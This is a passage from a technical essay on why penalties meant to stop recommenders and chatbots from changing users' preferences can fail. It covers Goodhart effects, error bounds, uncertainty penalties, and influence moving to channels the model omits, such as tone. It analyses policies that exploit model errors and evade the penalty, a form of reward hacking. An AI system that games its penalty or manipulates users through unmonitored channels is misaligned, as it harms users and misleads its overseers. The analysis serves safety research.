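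Extremal effects occur when optimization pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose the users in the log watched at most five political videos a day, and their views moved a little with each one. A model that fit a straight line to their data might be badly wrong about someone who watches 50. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes: a model too simple for the true relationship, and a relationship that changes beyond some threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimization increases.

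In a causal Goodhart effect, the optimizer changes something that was correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. A model of preference change could make a similar error. People who are secure in their tastes might choose varied content and also have stable tastes, so the model could learn that variety keeps tastes stable. A policy that then shows varied content to impressionable users gets a low predicted penalty for changing their tastes, even though their tastes do change.

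The adversarial kind involves another agent with its own aims. If video makers learn that a platform demotes clips predicted to change viewers' preferences, they may re-edit their clips until the model rates them harmless, while keeping the persuasive parts. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

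These kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together. They describe causes at a different level from the ways a preference penalty can fail. The table pairs four such failures with the closest Goodhart effects.

| How the penalty fails | Closest Goodhart effect | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The policy steers users into states the model predicts badly | Extremal | Thin data can cause the same failure within the range of the log, which is closer to regressional |
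| The policy influences people in ways the model leaves out | Causal | An ignored cause can also produce regressional or extremal effects, and an agent that changes it produces a cobra effect |
| The policy shapes the data used to retrain its model | Causal | The taxonomy treats the proxy as a fixed rule, and retraining changes the rule |
| Deployment makes the model out of date | Causal or extremal | The relationship can be correct at first and fail only because the policy acts on it |

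Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the last of these with windmills. A correct model of wind speed shows where to build them, but building many changes the wind.

The adversarial category fits least well. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that it is too broad and that its definition refers to agents, while the definitions of the regressional and extremal kinds are statistical. This matters for a trained recommender, because its failures belong to the other three categories if it is just the designer's tool for searching through policies, but every failure in the table could be adversarial if it counts as an agent that the designer has given an incentive. The taxonomy also covers more than exploitation, since a badly chosen penalty, as well as a wrong prediction, can make a proxy depart from what the designer wants.

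### The argument for expecting exploitation

The case for expecting a penalty of this kind to fail has four premises:

1. The learned model makes errors.
2. Some of these errors make harmful behaviour look better than it is.
3. The policy can produce that behaviour.
4. Training finds it.

The conclusion is that the penalty understates how much the trained policy changes people's preferences.

Almost everyone would accept the first premise, but one can still argue that the errors are harmless. If the model's score for every policy is within a small amount *ε* of the truth, the bound limits the shortfall to 2*ε*. John Wentworth makes this point in the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post that introduces a paper of the same name. He concludes that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation, because in the standard examples the proxy stops being even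 roughly right once people optimize it.

This reading of the bound seems correct, because the guarantee requires the model to be accurate for every policy that training might choose, and a platform can measure accuracy only on the histories it has. A model could predict held-out users very well and still be far off for users whom a new policy has steered for months. Small errors at each step can also add up over a long interaction.

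Errors matter less when the true differences between policies are large. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were evenly spaced, with an error of standard deviation 1 in each estimate. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) acknowledged that a mistake in the simulation had made their published figures too optimistic. With a spacing of 1, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first published, and it is the best option 73 percent of the time. With a spacing of 3, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98 percent of the time. So if manipulative policies are much worse than safe ones by the designer's own measure, moderate errors won't hide the difference.

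The harm from exploiting a model's error depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus a random error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the options with the highest proxy scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value, so more optimization would make the outcome worse. Nobody appears to have measured which kind of error preference-dynamics models make, but models that extrapolate to unfamiliar histories seem more likely to make occasional very large errors.

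The second premise is about the direction of the errors, which can also work against the policy. A model might predict that a harmless cooking series will transform its viewers, and the trained policy will then avoid the series. Viewers miss something they would have enjoyed, but they aren't manipulated. But if each error were equally likely to help or hurt a policy, a large set of policies would almost certainly include some that benefit. The chance that 100 independent errors are all unfavourable is about 1 in 10^30.

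A designer can deliberately bias a model's errors toward underestimating policies. Buckman and colleagues recommend doing this through pessimism, which means lowering a policy's score wherever the data leave its value uncertain. They prove that a fully pessimistic method no longer needs data about every policy to guarantee a good choice. But the method underestimates more policies and may pass over good ones that are unfamiliar. It also depends on a sound estimate of the uncertainty. Ordinary training doesn't add this bias, since it only rewards accurate prediction of recorded choices. If the log doesn't contain a form of influence, the model will probably make the dangerous error of failing to predict it, because the training data provide little basis for predicting that effect.

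Whether the policy can reach these errors depends on which actions the designer allows. The six slate types in the 2022 experiment allowed about 60 million sequences over ten steps, but no unfamiliar kind of content. A video platform chooses from an enormous catalogue and a chatbot can write almost any sentence, so their policies can produce behaviour much further from the data.

A policy can exploit a model's error even if real users never reach the state that the model misjudges. The policy trains in the model, so only simulated users have to reach that state. If real people close the app long before then, the policy still has a positive value gap, and the designer gets a recommender that drives people away instead of changing their preferences.

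The fourth premise is uncertain because training doesn't compare every possible policy. It makes a series of small improvements and eventually stops. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes this process geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are roughly how often it takes each action in each state, and together the possible policies fill a many-sided solid. The true reward and the proxy each increase fastest in a particular direction. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, increasing the proxy at first increases the true reward too. The path then reaches a side of the solid and has to turn, after which the true reward may start to fall. This risk grows as training continues, but the true reward can also keep rising to the end. A policy trained only briefly may therefore never reach the part of the path where the true reward falls.

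In this picture, only the reward is wrong. A preference-dynamics model can also be wrong about where actions lead, so the solid may have the wrong shape. Another comment on the post points out that reinforcement learning with language models is probably very unlike this idealized climb.

Whether a policy learns to exploit an error also depends on the kind of error. If the model is wrong about a single strange sequence, and every similar sequence scores badly, training is unlikely to come across it. But when an error grows gradually, as with an underestimate that worsens with each extra political video, the policy earns more reward with every small step towards it. Neural networks usually give similar predictions for similar inputs, so many of their errors are probably gradual.

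Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the error is in the predicted preference change. The penalized objective also includes engagement, so a policy could instead exploit an overestimate of clicks. Such a policy will bore users without necessarily changing them, and the platform can correct the model when it sees fewer clicks than predicted. But if people's preferences change more than predicted, the platform has no direct record of it, and clicks may even rise. Errors in the penalty can therefore persist long after the platform has fixed the errors in predicted engagement.

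## Steering users into states the model predicts badly

A preference-dynamics model is trained on a platform's log, and it extrapolates when it makes predictions for users, histories or recommendations that the log doesn't cover. A policy trained against the model can score well by steering users into states where the model has little data and underestimates how much their preferences would change.

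### Where the log runs thin

Few people have extreme preferences, so a log contains few examples of how such people respond to recommendations, and those examples can be unrepresentative. Suppose most of the conspiracy theorists in a log have held their views for years, and another video barely changes them. A model trained on their histories may predict that another video would barely change anyone with such views. If a new policy turns ordinary viewers into conspiracy theorists within a month, their views may still be changing quickly, and the model will underestimate the change.

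A log also contains fewer long histories than short ones, because many users leave. The people who stay for years may differ from those who leave, so even a large sample of long histories can be a poor guide to how a typical user would respond to years of recommendations.

Unusual sequences of content are even harder to cover, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. In the 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, half of the logged histories came from a recommender that picked at random from 72 slate types, including all six that the trained policies could use. The chance of it picking only from those six for ten steps in a row is (1/12)^10, or about 1 in 60 billion. The other half mostly used an even mixture, which wasn't one of the six. So the 10,000 histories almost certainly included no complete history like the ones the trained policies would produce. The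 model could still generalize from similar histories because all the simulated users changed by the same rule, but real people are probably less regular.

Designers usually test a model on part of the log held out from training. The old policies produced that part too, so the test measures accuracy only on the kinds of user history those policies tended to create. Suppose 99 percent of the log comes from ordinary users, for whom the model's average error is 0.01, and 1 percent comes from users with extreme tastes, for whom it is 0.5. The average error on held-out data is about 0.015. If a new policy gives half of all users extreme tastes, the average error rises to 0.255, about 17 times as high, although the model has not changed.

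A platform that has used several recommenders could run a harder test by training the model on data from some of them and testing it on data from another. This would show how accurately the model predicts under an unfamiliar policy. But a policy trained against the model would still be unlike any earlier recommender, and the training would favour policies that score well because of the model's errors.

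### An example with a threshold

Suppose a video service can set how provocative its recommendations are, on a scale from 0 to 5. A setting of *a* earns *a* points of engagement, and the designer subtracts 4 points for each unit of predicted preference change. Past recommenders never went above 2, and within that range a setting of *a* shifted preferences by 0.1*a*. A model that fits a straight line to these data predicts the same rule for every setting. In reality, settings above 2 shift preferences by an additional 0.5(*a* − 2).

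The predicted score is *a* − 4(0.1*a*) = 0.6*a*, which rises up to *a* = 5. The true score equals the predicted score up to *a* = 2 and then falls.

| Setting *a* | Predicted shift | True shift | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
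| 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

The policy picks setting 5, which has a predicted score of 3.0 but a true score of −3.0. The best setting is 2, with a true score of 1.2. The model is exactly right about every setting in the log, so testing it on held-out data from the log would not reveal the error.

A designer who distrusts the result might increase the weight on the penalty, but this doesn't help, because the weight multiplies the predicted shift, which is wrong. With a weight of *w*, the predicted score is (1 − 0.1*w*)*a*, so the policy picks 5 for any weight below 10 and 0 for any weight above it. It never picks 2, the best setting for every weight between about 1.7 and 10.

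Limiting the policy to settings between 0 and 2 would solve the problem here, because the designer can see where the data stop. Finding that limit is much harder when an action is a list of videos from a catalogue of millions and its effect depends on everything the user has watched before.

### How errors build up over a long interaction

The threshold example has only one step. Over many steps, an early error puts the simulated user in the wrong state, and the model bases every later prediction on that error.

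To bound the damage, suppose that an interaction has *H* steps, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the model's error is never more than *e*. The error is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event. If the model predicts a 30 percent chance that a user will become more partisan and the true chance is 32 percent, the distance is at least 0.02.

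Now start with an interaction that follows the model throughout, and replace the model's predictions with the true rule one step at a time. Replacing the prediction made after step *t* can affect only the *H* − *t* steps that remain. Their total reward is between 0 and *H* − *t*, so its expected value changes by at most *e*(*H* − *t*). Adding up all the replacements gives the most that the policy's score under the model can differ from its true score:

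*e*(*H* − 1) + *e*(*H* − 2) + … + *e* = *eH*(*H* − 1)/2

With an error of 0.02, the limit over ten steps is 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is a useful guarantee. Over 100 steps it rises to 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing, and beyond 101 steps it rules out nothing. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of result the simulation lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Kearns and Singh with the first proof, in 2002, and notes the same quadratic growth with the number of steps.

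The bound is looser than it needs to be. Imagine running the model and the real system side by side with matched random choices. Once the two histories have separated, they can't separate again, but the calculation above counts later errors as if they could. The chance that the histories still match after *t* predictions is at least (1 − *e*)^*t*. If the policy loses at most 1 point for each step after they separate, the limit becomes

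*H* − [1 − (1 − *e*)^*H*]/*e*

This is 0.85 for ten steps and 57 for 100 steps. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a similarly improved limit, which grows less than proportionally to the model's error and is the tightest possible general bound. An uncertainty of 57 points out of 100 is still far too large for choosing between policies.

A model that is very accurate at each step can still have this problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the next state of a text environment, including some that predict what a user will say or want. It cites one-step accuracy of about 99 percent in simple, structured environments. If errors at that rate were independent, only 37 percent of 100-step simulations would contain no errors.

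A typical policy's value gap will be well below these limits, because errors in opposite directions often cancel. But training favours policies for which the errors add up to a higher score.

All these limits require the error to be small in the states that the new policy visits, though the first can also use the average error over those states. For the platform with a held-out error of 0.015, the first limit says a ten-step score is off by at most 0.7 points. The designer calculated that figure from the log, so it doesn't apply to a new policy that moves half of all users to the extremes. If the error averages 0.255 over the states that policy visits, the limit rises to 11.5 points, more than the 10 points possible.

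Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, prove a bound for a designer who knows the model's error only on the old policy's data. Call that error *m*, and let *d* be the largest total-variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any situation. Their setting discounts future rewards by a factor *γ* per step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − *γ*). If no reward exceeds 1, the model overestimates the new policy by at most

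2*γ*(*m* + 2*d*)/(1 − *γ*)² + 4*d*/(1 − *γ*)

For an effective horizon of ten steps and an error of 0.02, the bound is 3.6 + 400*d*. The highest possible total is 10, so the bound guarantees nothing once *d* exceeds 0.016. Any policy worth training would differ from the old one by more than that. Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic because it ignores a model's ability to generalize to new situations.

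Errors in the score itself build up more slowly. A penalized objective takes each step's score from the model, so the score can be wrong even when the simulated history is right. If each score is off by at most *r*, these errors add up to at most *rH* over *H* steps, a bound that grows in proportion to the horizon rather than its square. The total error can still be large, as it was for the overestimated natural-shift scores in the 2022 experiment.

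### What happened with simulated robots

Model-based reinforcement learning trains a policy partly or wholly in a learned model of its environment. Researchers in this field have worried for years about policies that exploit errors in the model. They mostly use simulated robots, so they can check a policy's true score as often as they like.

Janner and colleagues tested how well a model generalizes by training it on data from a single policy. They then kept training the policy and measured the model's error on each later version. The error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had produced the data, but it grew more slowly when the model had more data. More data therefore made the model more accurate for nearby policies as well as for the original one.

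They also varied how far ahead the model had to predict, using a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Their method starts each prediction from a state the robot has actually been in, predicts a few steps ahead, and then starts again from another such state. Predicting a single step gave much of the benefit, and the best schedule increased the length from 1 to 15 steps during training. Predicting 200 steps worked less well, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

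With short simulations, the policy didn't seem to exploit the model. Its scores under the model closely tracked its true scores on Hopper, and the model tended to underestimate its scores on the other robots. This is good evidence that a policy trained in an imperfect model won't necessarily exploit it. However, *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) cautions that the theoretical analysis by Janner and colleagues can't rule out exploitation.

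The method probably benefited from continuing to collect real data under the current policy, which allowed the model's errors to be corrected, and from never simulating far from a real state. A recommender's designer could copy the second feature by starting every simulation from a real user's history. But a penalty on preference change also requires an estimate of what the user's preferences would have been under a safe policy since they joined. Even with simulations that start from real histories, this may mean predicting months or years of a history that never happened.

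### Penalizing the model's uncertainty

A platform that trains only on its logs gets no corrections during training. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the offline setting, and their main answer to exploitation is to lower the policy's reward wherever the model is uncertain. In *MOPO* (2020), Yu, Thomas and colleagues replace the reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s* with

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λu*(*s*, *a*)

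Here *u* estimates the model's error for that state and action, and *λ* sets how heavily that estimate counts. If *u* is never smaller than the true error and *λ* is large enough, a policy's penalized score under the model can't exceed its true score. Yu and colleagues also prove that the trained policy's true score is at least any other policy's true score minus twice that other policy's total penalty. The old policy's penalty should be small because the model learned from data that policy produced, so the new policy shouldn't do much worse.

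In the threshold example, suppose the uncertainty penalty is zero up to 2 and then grows by *k* points for each further unit. Above 2, the policy maximizes 0.6*a* − *k*(*a* − 2). If *k* is more than 0.6, it correctly picks 2. If *k* is less than 0.6, it picks 5, as before. The true score falls below the predicted one by 2 points for each unit above 2, so the penalty can understate the error by almost 70 percent and the policy will still pick correctly.

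Yu and colleagues tested this on two tasks that required a robot to leave the range of its data. In one, the data came from policies learning to make a four-legged "ant" run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at a 30-degree angle. In the other, the data came from a two-legged "cheetah" running, and the new task rewarded it for jumping. The table gives average scores.

| Task | Best run in the log | Learned model, no uncertainty penalty | Learned model, with uncertainty penalty |
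|---|---|---|---|
| Ant running at an angle | 2,312 | 14 | 2,531 |
| Cheetah jumping | 1,809 | 2,971 | 4,017 |

Without the penalty, the ant's policy scored almost nothing, although its log contained runs that scored over 2,000. The cheetah's policy beat the best run in its log even without the penalty, so extrapolation isn't always harmful. The penalized method had the higher average score on 11 of 12 standard tests, though results often varied widely between training runs.

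The exception was a log for Hopper that mixed expert runs with mediocre ones. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the penalized policy scored 24, the unpenalized one scored 56, and a policy that imitated the log scored 112. A designer who has records of good behaviour may do better to stay close to that behaviour than to use a model to search for something new.

Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020) also build a pessimistic model in *MOReL*, where a policy's score is approximately a lower limit on its real performance. According to Yu and colleagues, this method ends a simulated run once uncertainty passes a threshold. They see an advantage in their own gradual penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That makes sense for a robot, but a person whose preferences have changed may not change back, so a firm cutoff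 looks safer for a preference penalty.

More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined the uncertainty penalty with PPO, the algorithm Carroll and colleagues used for their recommenders, and extended the approach from simulation to real robots. Nobody appears to have tested the penalty on a learned model of preference change.

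### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The guarantee depends on *u* never falling below the model's true error. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate this error, because that would require knowing the true dynamics. Designers have to estimate it, usually with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same data. Where the models' predictions differ, the data probably don't settle the answer. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts, rather than the disagreement between models. They acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee, though it worked well enough in their tests.

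The models in an ensemble can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Suppose the log in the threshold example is slightly noisy, and the designer fits several straight lines to it, with slopes between 0.09 and 0.11. At a setting of 5, they predict shifts between 0.45 and 0.55. The true shift is 2.0, so the disagreement of 0.1 is far smaller than the error. If the designer uses the disagreement as *u* and multiplies it by the original penalty weight of 4, the penalized score is 0.6*a* − 0.08*λa*. The policy picks 5 when *λ* is below 7.5 and 0 when *λ* is above it, and never picks the correct setting of 2. More flexible models would disagree more above the threshold, but nothing in the log would make their disagreement match the size of the error.

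Modeling people adds a further difficulty because the log doesn't record their preferences. A robot's next position can be measured, so more data will eventually reveal that a model predicts it badly. A preference-dynamics model has to infer preferences from choices, and every model in the ensemble normally uses the same assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, all the models will infer the same wrong preferences. More clicks would bring their estimates closer together without making them more accurate, so low uncertainty would reflect only the shared assumption.

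Even with the right choice model, different estimates of a user's preferences can imply the same choices. An ensemble will reveal this only if its members produce different estimates. If they all assume the same general shape for the distribution of preferences, as the model in the 2022 experiment did, their estimates will tend to agree whether or not that shape is right.

The effect of the penalty also depends on what kind of uncertainty it includes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from limited data from randomness that more data would not remove. The estimate that Yu and colleagues use includes both. This could backfire in a recommender, because penalizing randomness rewards the policy for making people more predictable. In the 2022 experiment, the recommender could already gain engagement by moving users to where they chose most consistently, and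 a penalty on the randomness in their choices would add to the incentive to do so.

Choosing *λ* is difficult for similar reasons. Yu and colleagues advise a larger value if *u* underestimates the true error and a smaller one if *u* greatly overestimates it. A robotics researcher can try several values and see which policy performs best, but the designer of a preference penalty would have to try those values on real users and still couldn't directly observe whose preferences had changed.

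### How caution can narrow what people see

Recommender researchers also train policies in learned models of users. Carroll and colleagues cite an early example, Virtual Taobao, a simulated online shop from 2018. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how an uncertainty penalty affects such a policy. The Matthew effect is the tendency for popular items to become more popular while others disappear from view.

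Their main dataset, KuaiRec, includes 1,411 people who each watched all 3,327 videos in a collection, so Gao and colleagues could look up a person's real reaction to any video a policy recommended. They trained a model of users' interests on a separate, ordinary log, trained policies in that model, and tested the policies on the complete records. The reward for each video was the share of its length that the person watched. A session ended when the policy repeated a category it had shown in the previous four rounds, or after 30 rounds.

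| Average result on KuaiRec | No penalty | Uncertainty penalty | Uncertainty penalty and diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per video | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Videos per session | 15.6 | 12.8 | 26.7 |
| Total reward per session | 12.0 | 11.4 | 20.5 |
| Share of videos from dominant categories | 36% | 48% | 38% |

The uncertainty penalty raised the reward per video by 16 percent. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the unpenalized policy relying on the model's errors about unfamiliar videos. If they are right, this is an example of exploitation in a recommender. But the penalty also moved recommendations towards the 12 dominant categories, out of 31, and people may enjoy those more, which could also explain the increase.

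Those dominant categories make up 80 percent of the items in the training data, so the model is more certain about them. A penalty on uncertainty therefore partly penalizes unpopular items. The policy also repeated categories sooner, and the resulting shorter sessions cancelled the gain per video. On a second dataset, KuaiRand, the penalty hardly changed the total, and the share from dominant categories rose only from 31 to 34 percent.

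Gao and colleagues address this by adding a reward for reaching histories after which past recommenders had shown many different items. In those cases the log contains reactions to a wide range of content from users with similar histories, so the reward favours both variety and good coverage. It raised the total from 11.4 to 20.5 on KuaiRec, almost entirely through longer sessions, and from 10.9 to 11.9 on KuaiRand. The size of the KuaiRec gain depends heavily on the test, since Gao and colleagues wrote the rule that ended sessions for repetition and tuned every method in the same environments they used for the comparison.

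The rule is based on two large logs, one of videos and one of music. Among users who were about equally active, those who saw or heard more repetitive content on one day were generally less likely to return the next. This is only a correlation, and people who are losing interest in an app might also explore it less.

The users in these tests had fixed tastes, so the results don't show whether narrower recommendations would change people's tastes, though this is a real possibility. The model has little data about people with unusual taste in music, so a cautious policy would keep offering them what the majority likes, and they might eventually come to prefer it. A designer could reduce this risk by penalizing only uncertainty about preference change, not uncertainty about whether the person will enjoy an item, since a wrong guess about enjoyment usually leads to nothing worse than a skipped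 song. But a model with little data on an item will often be uncertain about both.

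## Ways of influencing people that the model leaves out

An influence channel is a way that a system's actions change a person's preferences. If a platform's model can't represent a channel, it will predict either no effect or the average past effect, however many users the platform's log covers. Collecting more varied data doesn't fix this, though it can improve the model when the log contains only a few examples of some behaviour.

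### What a model can leave out

The model may leave out facts about the person, such as their mood, their trust in the system or their beliefs about the world. Suppose a news app makes some readers anxious, and anxious readers more quickly develop a taste for alarming stories. If the app's log doesn't distinguish anxious readers from calm ones, the model will predict the same change for both, no matter how many readers are added to the log.

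Leaving a variable out of the model is sometimes harmless. In the 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the network predicted preferences well without estimating what the simulated users expected to see next, because those expectations depended on the sets of recommendations in the log. But a real person's mood also depends on health and family, which a platform usually doesn't record.

The model can also leave out features of the system's own actions, such as their tone, timing or order. Suppose a chatbot's log records the topic of each reply but not its tone. One reply in ten was warm and shifted the user's preferences by 0.5, and the others had no effect. Even with unlimited data, the model would predict a shift of 0.05 for every reply. A new policy that was always warm would cause ten times that shift. The log contains many warm replies, but they aren't labeled as warm. A penalty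 on uncertainty wouldn't help, because models trained on this log would make the same prediction.

A platform can fix this omission by recording tone. Chatbot logs usually contain the full text of a conversation, so a model could learn the effect of tone from that text, but not from topic labels alone.

Influence can also travel through other people. A recommender might show provocative political videos to the most talkative member of a family, who then changes the views of the others. A model that predicts each person's preferences from their own viewing history leaves this out. The natural-shift baseline can be wrong for the same reason. If a platform gives some users random recommendations to see how their tastes develop, their friends may still use the ordinary recommender and pass on its influence. The baseline will then include some of the influence it is meant to exclude.

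### Evidence from conversations with chatbots

Recent experiments show that a chatbot's manner can change what people want. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion or disclosing things about itself. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters or political policy.

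After a month, people whose chatbot sought a relationship were 5.8 points more interested, on a 100-point scale, in future AI companionship than people whose chatbot avoided one. They also felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6.0 points, and believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious, by 4.9 points. They didn't find the chatbot more helpful, and their wellbeing was no better. Discussing personal matters raised interest in companionship by 7.5 points. A model that recorded only the topics of conversations could learn the effect of discussing personal matters but would miss the effect of the chatbot seeking a relationship.

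The changes took time to appear. Kirk and colleagues had another 1,506 people talk to a chatbot once, and a month later its manner had made no detectable difference to their interest in companionship or their beliefs about AI consciousness. Data from single sessions could therefore miss the effect even if they recorded the chatbot's manner perfectly. Ratings of enjoyment could also mislead a designer. Over 20 sessions, the relationship-seeking chatbot's lead in ratings of how engaging it was fell from 11 points to 4, while sadness at the end of conversations grew.

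But a warmer tone doesn't always make a system more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts recommended for a fictional flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. With either tone, it explained the arguments through the person's work or hobbies for some people but not others. The neutral assistant without personal explanations changed people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and personal explanations each made the assistant less persuasive on their own, but combining them restored its persuasiveness.

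A model that included both features but only added their effects would therefore get the combination wrong. The choice of outcome also matters, because a penalty based on confidence could differ between assistants that had much the same effect on what people did. In all four groups, most people who had initially approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, and Yazan and colleagues detected no difference between groups in these decisions.

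Adding trust to the model might not solve the problem. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but neither warmth nor personal explanations influenced people through trust. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personalities and found no significant differences in how much people trusted them, although the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

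These experiments support including tone in a model of influence, but they don't establish that tone has one general effect. Emojis in a single conversation about a budget are different from a month with a chatbot that acts like a friend. None of the experiments trained a policy against a preference penalty, so they also can't show whether such training would move influence from one channel to another.

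### How a penalty can move influence elsewhere

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Let *x* be the amount of influence a system exerts through a channel in the model, such as its choice of topics, and *y* the amount through an omitted channel, such as tone. Neither can be negative. Each unit of either brings 3 points of engagement and shifts the user's preferences by one unit. Exerting influence costs the system (*x*² + *y*²)/2 points, so each additional unit through a channel costs more than the last. The user's limited time means that *x* + *y* can't exceed 4. Without a penalty, the score is

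3(*x* + *y*) − (*x*² + *y*²)/2

The highest score comes from *x* = *y* = 2, which shifts the user's preferences by 4. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 points for each unit of predicted shift. The model predicts a shift of *x*, so the penalty is 3*x*, which cancels the engagement gained through *x*. The policy sets *x* to zero and maximizes 3*y* − *y*²/2, which gives *y* = 3.

| Penalty per unit of *x* | *x* (the predicted shift) | *y* | Real shift, *x* + *y* |
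|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With a penalty of 3, the predicted shift falls from 2 to 0, so the designer would think the problem was solved. The real shift falls only from 4 to 3, and the system uses the omitted channel more than before. A penalty of 2 halves the predicted shift but does not reduce the real one.

The penalty can even increase the real shift. If each unit of *y* changed preferences twice as much as each unit of *x*, the real shift would be 6 without a penalty and 7 with a penalty of 2. A penalty of 3 would bring it back to 6, and larger penalties would not reduce it further.

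This displacement depends on the assumption that the two channels compete for the user's time. Without the limit of 4, the system would use 3 units of each channel, and the penalty would remove *x* without increasing *y*, so the real shift would fall by half. If the channels reinforced each other, penalizing one could also make the other less useful. But Yazan and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement doesn't guarantee safety. Warmth made an assistant that gave personal explanations more persuasive, but the most persuasive assistant was neutral and gave none, so a policy penalized for personal explanations could still use that one.

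The engagement gained through *y* must also count in the training score. This could happen if the platform measures engagement from real clicks but calculates the penalty from a learned model. If the policy trains entirely in a simulation where tone has no effect on clicks or preferences, training doesn't favour a manipulative tone, though the policy might still adopt one by chance. Omitting a channel is therefore dangerous when the score includes the channel's benefits but leaves out its effects on preferences.

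### What happens to attributes missing from an objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about incomplete objectives. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so lowering one attribute makes it possible to raise another.

If optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

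A second theorem gives the conditions under which this leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. The person's utility and the resource constraint must increase continuously with every attribute, and the objective must do the same with every attribute it includes. At least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. For any level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a state changed far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad. The result holds for any optimization method that eventually pushes the objective as high as it can go.

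Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a recommender. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing equally, but its objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 units of each, for a total of 20. The state that scores highest on the objective has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or wellbeing, for a total of about 14.1. As the system optimizes, total value rises at first and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include. The loss in this example is limited because negative amounts also have positive squares, so pushing diversity or wellbeing below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

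In a preference penalty, the missing attribute is the stability of people's preferences against influence through the omitted channel. The first theorem suggests that the policy will use this channel as much as it can. In the calculation above, the policy stops at *y* = 3 because further influence would lower its objective. This violates the theorem's assumption that sacrificing a missing attribute always helps the policy. People's preferences may also only move so far. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect displacement, but they don't estimate its size.

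If a system can keep all the missing attributes constant, improving its objective benefits the person. But the designer would need a way to protect a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider revising the objective repeatedly so that it always includes the attributes the person currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

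A designer using a preference penalty could add tone to the model after noticing its effects. Training could then move influence to a third channel, such as timing. The designer would have to detect these new effects using evidence from people whose judgement the system may already have changed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such gaps in a model to gaps in contracts between people, and argues that researchers should treat them as a fundamental problem, not just poor engineering.

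### Removing the incentive to change preferences

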